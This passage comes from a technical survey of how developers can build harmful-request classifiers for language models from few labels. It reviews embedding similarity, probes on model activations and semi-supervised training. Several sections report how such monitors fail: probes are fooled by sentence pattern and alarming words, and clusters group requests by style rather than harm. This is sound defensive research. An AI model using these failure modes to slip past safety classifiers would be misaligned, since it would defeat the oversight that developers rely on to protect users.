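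Labelling a few items from each predicted cluster can save a great deal when harmful requests have their own cluster. In Proposition B.2, Dong and colleagues assume that every true class is the majority in one predicted cluster, and that minorities make up at most 1/c of any cluster, where c is at least 2. With K clusters, labelling

m ≥ log(2K/δ) / log(c)

random items from each then finds at least one example of every class with probability at least 1 − δ. For two clusters, c = 2 and δ = 0.05, this takes seven labels per cluster, or 14 in all, compared with 2,995 labels for a random search. If minorities are at most a tenth of each cluster, four labels are enough.

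The proposition assumes that harmful requests dominate a cluster, which is the claim in doubt. For a harmful cluster containing 0.1% of traffic, the clustering error would have to be below 0.05% to ensure this, and the bound of 1.2% is 24 times too large. If harmful requests are scattered evenly, 14 labeled requests have only a 1.4% chance of including a harmful one.

Many real clusters may fall between these extremes. If 3% of the requests in a cluster are harmful, labeling 99 randomly chosen requests gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful request. The developer still cannot give the whole cluster one label, but the examples found there can help train an ordinary classifier.

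Reweighting lowers r by making each harmful request count for more. Suppose two harmful requests are on average 1.5 times as similar to each other as a harmful request is to a harmless one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, r is 99.85%. If harmful requests carried half of the total weight, r would be 40%. But a developer would need to know which unlabelled requests are harmful to reweight them this way.

A rough classifier can partly stand in for that knowledge. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the first stage passed on 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged about 0.9% of that subset. Building the similarity graph from such a subset would make harmful requests less rare. But any harmful request the first stage misses would be absent from the graph, and the remaining harmless requests would probably be those that look most like harmful ones.

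Developers can also give more weight to the examples labelled harmful, but this magnifies labelling mistakes. Among 10,000 randomly sampled requests, about ten are harmful. If annotators wrongly mark 0.1% of the harmless requests as harmful, they add about ten more, and half of the extra weight goes to errors. Kumar and colleagues found that repeating the rare examples during training helped only marginally and often amplified label noise. Their annotators also struggled to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they saw was inoffensive.

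When harmful requests are scattered across mostly harmless clusters, reweighting can change a cluster's label but cannot separate the harmful requests in it from the harmless ones. If the harmful requests get enough weight to determine the label, the developer blocks the whole cluster, including the harmless majority. A classifier that looks at individual requests can still benefit from reweighted labels, but it then gains nothing from the clusters.

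A developer can rule out a classifier that allows everything by setting separate error targets for each class, such as 90% recall and a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, a bound on average clustering error alone guarantees 90% recall only if the bound is at most 0.01%.

These targets remain meaningful when harmful requests are scattered, but checking them takes many labels. Showing with 95% confidence that recall is above 90% requires the classifier to catch all of 29 randomly chosen harmful requests, and finding 29 means labeling about 29,000 random requests. A developer could find them with fewer labels by searching clusters already known to contain harmful requests. But that test would leave out the scattered requests, which a cluster-based classifier is most likely to miss, so it would probably overstate recall.

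## Where harmful requests lie in embeddings and activations

A few labels can identify a whole group of harmful requests only if those requests lie near each other and away from harmless ones. Researchers have measured this in embeddings, the vectors produced by models built for comparing texts (sentence encoders), and in activations, the vectors a language model computes at each layer while processing a text. In embeddings, harmful requests tend to lie close to harmless ones on the same subject. Activations contain a usable signal of harm, but training a classifier to detect it generally requires labels, and the classifier can learn the wrong signal from them.

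### How close harmless near-copies come

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, tested 11 encoders, all from 2024 or earlier, on pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe. Raw cosine similarities are hard to compare across encoders, because some encoders give almost any two texts a high score. Random pairs of prompts averaged 0.09 with one encoder and 0.72 with another. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled each similarity using m, the encoder's average for random pairs:

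normalised similarity = (cos − m) / (1 − m)

A random pair then scores 0 on average and an identical pair scores 1. A raw cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.89 with the first encoder but only 0.64 with the second.

In their first test, Kim and colleagues took 939 unsafe prompts from Do-Not-Answer, a public collection of requests that models should refuse. They had GPT-4 change a small part of each prompt to make five safe versions, and recorded how similar the closest one was to the original. The average ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the encoder. Random pairs were far less similar, even though about a quarter of them consisted of two unsafe prompts. Sharing a subject and some wording therefore seems to raise the similarity of two requests much more than both being harmful does.

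The true figure is probably higher, because five rewrites are a small sample of the possible safe requests and GPT-4 sometimes changed more than it had to. For example, it rewrote a question about how to cause somebody the most pain into questions about relieving pain.

The second test used 250 pairs based on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. There are ten kinds of pairs, with 25 pairs of each. The table shows eight of the kinds, with similarities averaged over the encoders.

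| What differs | Unsafe version | Safe version | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical framing | Why Hitler was right to attack Poland | Why Hitler attacked Poland | 0.64 |
| Context | Stealing a car | Stealing a car in a video game | 0.59 |
| Definition | How to engage in terrorism | What terrorism is | 0.52 |
| Real or fictional person | A date's mental health history | Donald Duck's mental health history | 0.50 |
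| Target | Gutting a human | Gutting a fish | 0.49 |
| Homonym | Killing a person | Killing a Python process | 0.42 |
| Private or public information | A cleaner's home address | The White House's address | 0.39 |
| Figurative language | Killing people at the airport | Killing time at the airport | 0.36 |

Encoders are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when a word changes its meaning, as "killing" does in "killing time", than in any other case, and worst when the subject stays the same and only the framing or setting makes the request acceptable. Policies often have to distinguish requests by framing or setting.

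A similarity of 0.6 is also close to the 0.62 that Ferrao and colleagues found between different people's accounts of what a prompt's author wanted. The comparison is rough because the encoders, and possibly the scales, differ. But it suggests that a threshold loose enough to group two wordings of one harmful request could also group that request with a similar harmless one.

Larger encoders separated the pairs somewhat better. In the Sentence-T5 family, the average similarity to the closest safe rewrite fell from 0.68 to 0.60 as the models grew from 110 million to 4.9 billion parameters. The best result, 0.57, came from a 7-billion-parameter language model converted into an encoder without labelled pairs. A similar model trained on labelled pairs did better on general embedding benchmarks but scored 0.63 here. Encoders from 2025 and 2026 may do better still, but general benchmark scores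 are a poor way to tell.

Kim and colleagues used short, simple English prompts and built the pairs to be close. Their results show that encoders place such harmful and harmless requests near each other, but not how often both kinds arrive in real traffic. If nobody asked about car theft in video games, the nearness of those questions to ones about real car theft would not hurt a classifier.

### Whether harmful topics form groups

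Kim and colleagues also measured whether unsafe prompts lie near others of the same kind. Each of the 939 prompts belongs to one of 12 harm categories. For each prompt, they found the ten most similar prompts in the collection and calculated the fraction in the same category, so a prompt with seven such neighbours scored 0.7. A category's purity is the average score of its prompts. Unlike ordinary cluster purity, which measures whether each cluster contains a single category, this measure uses only each prompt's neighbours, so no one has to choose a number of clusters.

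Requests for personal information had the highest purity, followed by requests expressing stereotypes. Disinformation had the lowest purity and hate speech the second lowest. Kim and colleagues attribute these differences to how varied each category is. Most requests for personal information ask for somebody's phone number, address or similar details, while the disinformation category covers health rumours, fake news about a competitor and spam comments.

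These comparisons are imperfect because the measure does not correct for category size. Randomly chosen neighbours would give a category with 20% of the prompts a purity of about 0.2, but one with 5% would get only about 0.05. More importantly, every prompt in this test is unsafe, so even perfect purity would show only that an encoder groups harmful requests by kind. Harmless requests on the same topics could still lie among them.

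In *HarmProfile*, a newer and much larger study, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected more than 80,000 harmful texts written by 23 language models, sorted them into 15 categories and plotted their embeddings in two dimensions. Hate, privacy violations and sexual content form tight, separate clusters. Fraud and illicit activity are more spread out and partly overlap with other categories.

Models, not users, wrote these texts, and the collection method may have affected how they cluster. The models worked on one subcategory at a time, which could make texts within it more alike, but a controller prompted them to change direction whenever they repeated themselves, which would spread the texts out. The evidence is also only visual, because Ma and colleagues give no score for tightness. They drew the plot with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort the sizes of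 clusters and the gaps between them.

Hate speech scatters in Kim and colleagues' test but clusters in Ma and colleagues' plot, possibly because they define it differently. Kim and colleagues count insults and obscene language as hate speech and put stereotypes about religion or race in a separate category, which had high purity. Ma and colleagues' hate category covers attacks on protected groups, so it is closer to that stereotypes category. Whether a category forms a cluster therefore depends partly on how it is defined.

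Harm categories also divide into narrower themes. Ma and colleagues grouped the texts in their high-risk categories into 131 themes, such as the stages of a malware attack. If each theme were a pure cluster of requests, naming them all would take only 131 labels.

The larger difficulty is finding all the themes. Ma and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write more than 5,000 hateful texts about protected groups. New topics appeared quickly at first but rarely after about 3,000 texts. The researchers then had another model suggest 100 topics outside this set, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote valid texts on all of them. A collection can therefore seem complete while missing many topics. A classifier built from its clusters would have no cluster for requests on those topics, and Rigollet's guarantee would not cover them.

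### How classes can be separable without forming clusters

Two classes are linearly separable if some weighted sum of a vector's entries is above a threshold for every member of one class and below it for every member of the other. This is a much weaker condition than forming two clusters, because the classes only have to differ consistently in one direction, and that difference can be tiny compared with the variation in other directions.

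Suppose requests cover twenty topics, and each request's vector has 22 entries. The first twenty entries represent the topics, with 10 for the request's own topic and 0 for the others. The 21st represents style, with 3 for a question and −3 for a command. The last is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. The table compares a harmful question about locks with five other requests.

| Other request | Cosine similarity |
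|---|---|
| Harmless question about locks | 0.98 |
| Harmful command about locks | 0.84 |
| Harmful question about medicines | 0.09 |
| Harmless question about medicines | 0.07 |
| Harmless command about medicines | −0.09 |

The nearest neighbour has the opposite harmfulness label. Clustering these vectors by cosine similarity separates them first by topic, then into questions and commands, and only then into harmful and harmless requests. It takes 80 clusters before each one contains only harmful or only harmless requests, so labelling the clusters requires at least 80 labels.

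A linear classifier can do the same job with two labeled examples, one harmful and one harmless question about locks. Subtracting the harmless question's vector from the harmful one's cancels topic and style, leaving 2 in the last entry and 0 everywhere else. Scoring requests along this direction with a threshold of 0 classifies them correctly on all twenty topics, including the nineteen without labels.

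The labeled examples have to be well chosen. Suppose the harmful example is a question and the harmless one is a command. The two then differ by 6 in style and only 2 in harm, so the classifier relies mostly on style.

| Request | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | 20 | Harmful (correct) |
| Harmless question | 16 | Harmful (wrong) |
| Harmful command | −16 | Harmless (wrong) |
| Harmless command | −20 | Harmless (correct) |

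If every harmful request in the test set is a question and every harmless one is a command, a classifier that labels questions harmful and commands harmless scores 100%. Labels that cover harmful and harmless examples of both styles would correct this classifier, but more labels with the same bias would not.

The harm entry is even harder to find without labels when harmful requests are rare. If half of the requests are harmful, the harm entry's variance is 1, compared with 9 for style. If 0.1% are harmful, its variance is 0.004, so style varies more than 2,000 times as much.

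As in the four-group example, relational distillation loses the harm signal if the student has too few outputs. With 22 outputs, the student can reproduce every similarity exactly, and a linear classifier works as well on its vectors as on the teacher's. If half of the requests are harmful, the best student with 21 outputs drops harm, because the average squared entry is 1 for harm, compared with 9 for style and 5 for each topic. A developer can therefore benefit from a teacher's similarities even when the clusters are wrong, but only if the student has enough outputs and the developer uses the labels to fit a classifier rather than to name clusters.

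### A direction for harm in activations

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, looked for such a direction in 12 small language models. They came from four families, each in three versions: the base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one with its tendency to refuse removed. The simplest method, as in the example, subtracts the average activations for 100 harmless prompts from the average for 100 harmful prompts, then scores new prompts along the resulting direction. A second method adjusts this direction so that harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones as often as possible.

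The table compares these directions with one found without harm labels and with three existing safety classifiers.

| Method | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted direction, 100 labels per class | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Difference of averages, 100 labels per class | 0.975 | 70.6% |
| Main variation of harmless prompts | 0.665 | below 5% |
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
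| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The first two rows show that a few hundred labels can produce a useful classifier. The difference-of-averages method stopped improving at about 50 labels per class. But both methods are supervised and use no unlabelled requests, so their success does not support the cluster assumption.

AUC also understates the differences between the directions. The first two rows differ by less than 0.01 in AUC but by nine percentage points in recall. The recall figures are themselves uncertain, because a 1% false-positive rate on 750 harmless test prompts amounts to only seven or eight prompts. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, a classifier with 79.7% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise more than twelve false alarms for every harmful request it caught.

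The third row of the table compares the harm direction with the direction in which harmless prompts differ most from each other. The average angle between them is 81.7°. Although the two are nearly perpendicular, harm overlaps with the main variation slightly more than chance would produce, because almost any two directions are even closer to perpendicular when vectors have many entries. In D dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.8/√D, ignoring its sign. These models have between 896 and 2,048 dimensions, which gives angles of roughly 88.5° to 89°. Llorente-Saguer measured 88.1° between the harm direction and random ones.

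The angle also cannot show whether clustering would find the harmful requests, because that depends on how much requests vary along each direction. In the example with twenty topics, the harm entry is exactly perpendicular to style whether its values are 1 and −1 or 100 and −100.

The AUC of 0.665 is better evidence. Random directions average about 0.64 across the 12 models, so the main variation of harmless prompts ranks requests by harm hardly better than a random direction does. Both figures are calculated after reversing any direction that ranks requests backwards, so neither can fall below 0.5. When harmful requests are rare, the main variation of all traffic is almost the same as that of harmless traffic, so a method that groups requests by this variation alone would miss most of the signal. Clustering on many directions at once could do better, but Llorente-Saguer did not test it.

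The direction also depends on how one reads the activations. The main results use the largest value of each entry over all the tokens (words or parts of words) in a prompt. Reading only the last token, after adding the markers that chat models expect, gives a direction about 73° away from the one the first method finds on the same text. This last-token direction works even better, with an average recall of 90.8% on the four instruction-following models. Removing it from the activations barely affects the first method, so there may be no single harm direction for a student to copy.

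The direction can also change when a developer retrains the model. In three of the four families, a direction fitted on the base model still worked well on the instruction-following version. In the fourth, Gemma 3, the direction turned by 73° between the two versions, and recall fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. Fitting a new direction on the instruction-following version restored performance and took only 100 labels per class.

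### Whether different harms share a direction

In the twenty-topic example, labels on one topic were enough for all the others because harm had the same direction in every topic. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this assumption in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained 55 linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each narrow kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hate. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts of its kind and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset.

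Each probe is a vector of weights. Shah and colleagues measured how many directions the 55 vectors span using the effective rank, the smallest number of directions that accounts for a chosen share of the vectors' total squared length. At a share of 95%, the effective rank was 1 in every layer but one, which means that in those layers the 55 probes all point in nearly the same direction.

This is encouraging for a developer who wants labels on one kind of harm to help with others. It also matches the favourable case in the earlier four-group example, where harmful requests resemble each other across topics. But the probes may agree because they share a direction that identifies Alpaca's style, since all of them had to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 65% on new data, with harmful prompts from a different collection and school maths problems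 as the harmless class.

Harmful requests can also share a direction without forming one cluster. The weights show how each kind of harm differs from harmless text, but not where the requests lie. Scams and racial hate can differ from ordinary requests in the same way and still be far apart, as locks and medicines are in the example.

The probes also did not group by type of harm. Shah and colleagues clustered the 55 weight vectors and compared the clusters with the dataset's broader harm categories, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. The average over layers was 0.0003 and the highest value was 0.07. If the vectors have nearly everything in common, the small differences between them may be mostly noise.

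Shah and colleagues removed a probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, which was still about 87% accurate. The signal that separates the two sets of prompts therefore lies in more than one direction. Some of it seems to come from individual words. The probes gave high harm scores to "weapon" in a sentence about a chef's kitchen tools and to "threat" in a forecast of thunderstorms.

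### Probes that learn the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mostly learn such surface patterns. They trained probes on seven language models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, but ranged from 0% to 43% on HarmBench and AdvBench, two collections of harmful prompts not used in training.

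An accuracy of 0% is far worse than guessing. The probe detects a difference between prompts, but it classifies all the new harmful ones as harmless. The training data probably explains this. The harmful examples came from two collections made up largely of questions, while the harmless ones came from Alpaca, which, like AdvBench, consists of instructions. A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well on the familiar data and very badly on AdvBench. The badly labelled classifier in the twenty-topic example shows the same pattern.

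Wang and colleagues tested the role of wording more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They gave these harmless prompts to probes trained on the original collections, and then had GPT-4o reword the prompts to change their sentence pattern too. The table shows accuracy for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless class.

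| Model | Collection | Original harmful prompts | Harmless rewrites, same pattern | Harmless rewrites, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
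| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless rewrites, including about three quarters of the AdvBench ones. When the sentence pattern changed, the probes classified most of them as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the pattern must have caused most of the false alarms. Rewording could also have made the prompts look more like Alpaca, which would help a probe that detects Alpaca's style classify them correctly.

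Two further results support this reading. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84–100% on familiar data, usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun processing the words, were still 94–98% accurate on familiar data. The collections are therefore easy to tell apart without understanding harm. Wang and colleagues also found false-positive rates of 40–80% on XSTest's harmless prompts, which suggests that the probes respond to alarming words as well as to sentence patterns.

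In their plots of the activations along the two main directions of variation, harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites lie together, while prompts from unfamiliar collections form their own clusters. Clustering these activations would therefore probably group prompts by collection or writing style instead of by harm. The plots show only two directions, so harmful and harmless prompts could still be more clearly separated in others.

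### Why the tests disagree

Llorente-Saguer's directions did much better on unfamiliar data. They were fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca and reached an average AUC of at least 0.96 on two other harmful collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) also reported good results for probes on Llama-3.1-8B in *Safety Beyond the Interface*. The three teams ran different tests.

| | Wang and colleagues | Llorente-Saguer | Khatri and colleagues |
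|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | Mostly questions | Instructions | Prompts from three safety datasets, one probe for each |
| Harmless training prompts | Instructions | Instructions | From the same dataset as the harmful ones |
| Test prompts | Unseen collections and harmless rewrites | Unseen collections | Held-out part of the training dataset |
| Measure | Accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUC, and recall at 1% false positives | F1 |
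| Result | 0–43% on unseen harmful collections | AUC of 0.96–0.98 on unseen harmful collections | 99.1%, 82.7% and 83.5% |

Part of the disagreement may come from the different measures used. Suppose a probe gives the harmful prompts in a new collection scores of 0.3 and 0.4, and the harmless ones 0.1 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it misses every harmful prompt, so its accuracy on them is 0%. But its AUC is 1, because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one. Some of Wang and colleagues' probes could therefore have ranked the prompts well despite their low accuracy. A developer has to set a threshold before new requests arrive, so accuracy at a fixed threshold is closer to performance in use. Llorente-Saguer's recall figures are more optimistic because they use a threshold set from the harmless prompts in the test set.

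The training data probably matters more. Llorente-Saguer used instructions for both classes, which removes the most obvious difference in form. He also removed final punctuation from every prompt, because AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and most Alpaca prompts do not. He had found that a classifier that checked only for final punctuation could separate the two collections with an AUC above 0.99. A cue like this can appear in any dataset that takes its harmful and harmless examples from different sources.

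The directions may still have relied partly on cues such as length or sentence form. They separated harmful prompts from XSTest's harmless prompts slightly better than from ordinary Alpaca instructions, even though XSTest's harmless prompts are meant to be hard to tell from harmful ones. Most XSTest prompts are short questions, which may have made them easier to separate. Llorente-Saguer did not pair them with their harmful counterparts. He also did not test harmless rewrites that keep a harmful prompt's pattern, which is the test that Wang and colleagues' probes failed. His results show that a direction can transfer between collections of harmful instructions, but they do not show whether it would pass that test.

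Khatri and colleagues tested each probe only on held-out examples from its own dataset, so their results correspond to Wang and colleagues' results on familiar data. Two of their three scores are still far below 98%, although the datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. One reason may be that harmful and harmless examples within a dataset come from the same source, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the source. The BeaverTails score, 82.7%, may also be lower because that dataset's labels describe the answers, not the requests. Khatri and colleagues conclude that harm is linearly separable in the activations, but their probe is a six-layer neural network, which could succeed even if no linear classifier did.

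Language models can still recognise harm when asked directly. Wang and colleagues asked three of the same models whether a prompt was harmful, and the models were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of those in two harmless collections. These are easy prompts, and they do not report the same test on the harmless rewrites. But a model's answer seems to draw on knowledge that neither the clusters in its activations nor a carelessly fitted probe captures. If a teacher can apply the policy, this is a reason to train the classifier on its verdicts instead of its similarity structure.

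## Experiments with few labels and many unlabelled requests

Classifiers can learn to recognise harmful requests from labels alone, so unlabelled requests are useful only if they add something to the labels. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, tested whether they do, and knew of no earlier study that had. All their methods use consistency training with altered requests, not relational distillation.

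### A test with 200 and 2,000 labels

Dinută and colleagues used WildGuardMix, a public dataset of harmful and harmless requests. After filtering, they had 77,013 requests for training and 1,696 for testing. In each run they kept the labels of 200 or 2,000 training requests, half of them harmful, and treated the rest as unlabelled. They repeated this with three random choices of labels and averaged the F1 scores. Their student was DeBERTa-v3-base, a text model with about 180 million parameters.

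The experiments compared three algorithms, which differ in when they use the student's own prediction as an artificial label. FixMatch requires only that the student is currently confident. MarginMatch also requires a stable history. If "harmful" clearly outscored "harmless" on the latest pass through the data but trailed it on earlier passes, MarginMatch may discard the prediction. MultiMatch gives the student three output layers, and each learns from the other two. It weights a prediction differently depending on whether the other two layers are both stable and agree, or only one is stable.

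They also compared two ways of altering a request. Back-translation translates it into Russian, German, French or Romanian and back into English. The other method uses two language models without safety restrictions to find potentially harmful words, replace them with alternatives that keep the same intent, and lightly paraphrase the rest. The table shows F1 on WildGuardMix's test set and on two datasets the student had not trained on, an OpenAI dataset and Aegis 2.0.

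| Method | Alteration | WildGuard, 200 labels | OpenAI, 200 | Aegis, 200 | WildGuard, 2,000 labels | OpenAI, 2,000 | Aegis, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | 0.748 | 0.531 | 0.642 | 0.828 | 0.659 | 0.769 |
| FixMatch | Back-translation | 0.746 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.846 | 0.628 | 0.749 |
| MarginMatch | Back-translation | 0.767 | 0.518 | 0.570 | 0.836 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
| MultiMatch | Back-translation | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.571 | 0.840 | 0.630 | 0.742 |
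| FixMatch | Rewrites | 0.783 | 0.544 | 0.670 | 0.854 | 0.595 | 0.776 |
| MarginMatch | Rewrites | 0.783 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.855 | 0.579 | 0.762 |
| MultiMatch | Rewrites | 0.795 | 0.589 | 0.672 | 0.856 | 0.585 | 0.776 |

On WildGuard, the best method raised F1 from 0.748 to 0.795 with 200 labels and from 0.828 to 0.856 with 2,000. Supervised training on all 77,013 labels reached 0.870. If supervised F1 rises by the same amount each time the number of labels doubles, it would reach 0.795 at about 770 labels. On that assumption, the unlabelled requests and the rewrites together replaced about 570 labels.

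The second gain, 0.028, is harder to judge. Dinută and colleagues describe supervised training as levelling off at about 2,000 labels, although training on the full dataset adds another 0.042. By that standard, 0.028 is also small.

Both gains are probably somewhat overstated, because they come from the best of six combinations on the test set. The study reports no spread across the three runs. It also set aside 8,557 labelled requests for validation, over 40 times as many as in the smaller training set. If those labels guided any choices, the experiment used more labels than its training sets contained.

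The same methods helped less with classifying a model's answers. The best one raised F1 from 0.586 to 0.611 with 200 labels and from 0.689 to 0.709 with 2,000. With 200 labels, back-translation did slightly better than rewriting on WildGuard's answers, possibly because the small rewriting models sometimes produced noisy text.

### Losses on other datasets

Unlabelled data made some classifiers worse on unfamiliar requests. With 200 labels, back-translation lowered F1 on Aegis 2.0 from 0.642 to between 0.546 and 0.571, while rewriting raised it to about 0.67.

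On the OpenAI set with 2,000 labels, all six semi-supervised classifiers did worse than supervised training. Rewriting, which helped most on WildGuard, lowered F1 the most here, by between 0.064 and 0.080. Increasing the number of labels from 200 to 2,000 raised the F1 of supervised training from 0.531 to 0.659, while that of MultiMatch with rewrites barely changed, from 0.589 to 0.585.

Dinută and colleagues suggest two reasons, the student's small size and the use of unlabelled requests only from WildGuardMix. The second would explain why more training on those requests helped on WildGuard and hurt elsewhere. The student learned which WildGuard requests belong together, but the OpenAI set has different requests and its own definition of harm. A developer could avoid part of this problem by taking unlabelled requests from its own traffic, at least until the traffic or the policy changed.

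### What the rewrites contribute

In consistency training, the alterations determine which requests count as the same. A rewriting model that follows its instructions could turn a question about opening a neighbour's lock into one about getting into the flat next door without a key, but not into one about opening the user's own lock, because that would change the intent. The rewriting models therefore add knowledge of harm that is not in the arrangement of the unlabelled requests. The gain shows that defining sameness with safety in mind is useful, but it is not evidence that requests cluster by harmfulness.

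Back-translation is a fairer test of that because it does not single out harmful words. Its results are mixed, but they do not refute the cluster assumption either. Dinută and colleagues found that many translations barely changed the text, and these connect a request to almost nothing new. Other translations, especially through Russian, changed the text completely, which may connect a request to others with a different label.

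The experiment also does not separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the unlabelled requests. Two rewrites of each of the 200 labelled requests would give a developer 600 labelled examples without further labelling. Dinută and colleagues did not report supervised training on such a set, so the other 76,813 requests may have contributed less than the results suggest.

The data are unlike real traffic. According to Dinută and colleagues, GPT models generated 85% of WildGuard's training set, and artificial requests may fall into neater groups than requests people write. Half of the requests in each labelled set were also harmful. Collecting even the smaller set by labelling random requests would take about 100,000 labels if 0.1% of requests were harmful.

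The F1 scores would not hold for such traffic either. If half of the test requests are harmful and precision and recall are both 0.856, then in traffic where only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the same classifier would raise 168 false alarms for every harmful request it caught.

### Unlabelled data and stronger pretrained models

DeBERTa is small by current standards, and a stronger model might get more from the same labels. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) studied this for images in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. They adapted two large pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2, to six tasks with between 1 and 80 labels per class. They fine-tuned with LoRA and AdaptFormer, which train only a small number of parameters. They chose the training settings without extra labels, which removes the concern about validation data. The table shows average accuracy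 over 12 combinations of task and number of labels.

| Training | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 56.3% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| Self-training from one model | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| Self-training from four models | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

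FixMatch did worse than training on the labels alone in every column. SoftMatch, which replaces FixMatch's strict confidence threshold with a gradual one, improved results with CLIP but worsened them with DINOv2.

Results differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The four published semi-supervised methods that Zhang and colleagues tested beat training on labels alone in 25 of 32 comparisons when the task was to recognise the type of scene in satellite images. They did worse than labels alone in 31 of 32 when the task was to judge depth in driving scenes. In one case, SoftMatch cut accuracy from 71.7% to 27.9%. One likely reason is that pretrained image models place similar scenes together, regardless of how far away the objects are. The alterations may also contribute, since cropping a picture can change how near a car seems. Harmful intent could resemble depth more than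 scene type, because it can change while the subject of a request stays the same.

Self-training produced a consistent gain when Zhang and colleagues combined several models. They fine-tuned two image models in two ways each on the labelled images, averaged the four resulting models' votes on each unlabelled image, and trained a new model on the averages. When they used a single model's votes instead, the results ranged from 3.1 points below training on labels alone to 1.1 points above it. The gain therefore came mostly from combining different models' votes. The unlabelled images served to pass those votes on to the new model, which is closer to response distillation than to learning from clusters.

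### Labels alone with a language model

*Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) is the closest comparison for harmful requests, and also uses WildGuardMix for training. Its method leaves a language model's parameters unchanged and uses only labelled requests. At each layer, it averages the activations of harmful and harmless requests separately, then scores a new request by its distance to the two averages. It then combines the scores from the most useful layers.

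With all the training labels, this reached an F1 of 0.862 to 0.885 on WildGuard with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The fully supervised DeBERTa reached 0.870, so the larger models made little difference there. They did better on the OpenAI set, reaching 0.707 to 0.742, while DeBERTa's best result, with 2,000 labels, was 0.659. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also report competitive results on WildGuard from as few as 1,000 labels. Neither study trained a large language model with unlabelled requests, so adding them might still help.

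Using the last layer only, Mahalanobis distance gave an average F1 of 0.863 over the four models and eight test sets, compared with 0.783 for ordinary straight-line distance. Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to directions in which requests vary widely for reasons other than harm. Suppose the averages of the harmful and harmless examples differ by 2 in harm and, by chance, by 2 in style. If the variance within each class is 0.25 for harm and 9 for style, and the two are independent, Mahalanobis distance weights harm by 2/0.25 = 8 and style by 2/9 = 0.22. Straight-line distance would weight them equally.

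This fits the evidence that harm is a direction in the activations rather than a pair of separate clusters. It also suggests that a developer could use unlabelled requests to estimate the variances and use the labelled ones only to estimate the averages. This would not require the cluster assumption, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues did not test it.

Their count of 1,000 labels leaves out what the language model had already learned. When they applied the method to versions of one model saved at successive points in its training, average F1 rose by only 6 points over most of pretraining, from 40 billion to 5 trillion words and word parts, and then by 10 points when the developers fine-tuned the model on example conversations. Such fine-tuning often includes requests that the model should refuse, so part of the success with few labels may depend on labels that other people had already supplied.

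### Voting by labelled neighbours

Nearest-neighbour classifiers test the idea behind the cluster assumption more directly, because they work only if similar requests tend to share a label. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) builds one from a small bank of labelled prompts, a sentence encoder and the activations of an ordinary language model. The paper reports F1 scores that match or exceed those of classifiers fine-tuned for the purpose across six areas of use, including security and staying on topic.

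Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested the method on harmful requests from Aegis 2.0, with 50 labelled examples per class. The method scores each new request by a vote among the 13 most similar examples, giving closer ones more weight. On requests of up to 256 tokens, the votes based on activations had an average AUC of 0.742 over two models with about 4 billion parameters. This suggests that neighbours tend to share a label, but a randomly chosen harmless request still scores as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmful one about a quarter of the time.

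Even this result does not come from general similarity alone, because the method places an instruction before each request that tells the language model to classify it. The activations may therefore partly contain the model's own classification.
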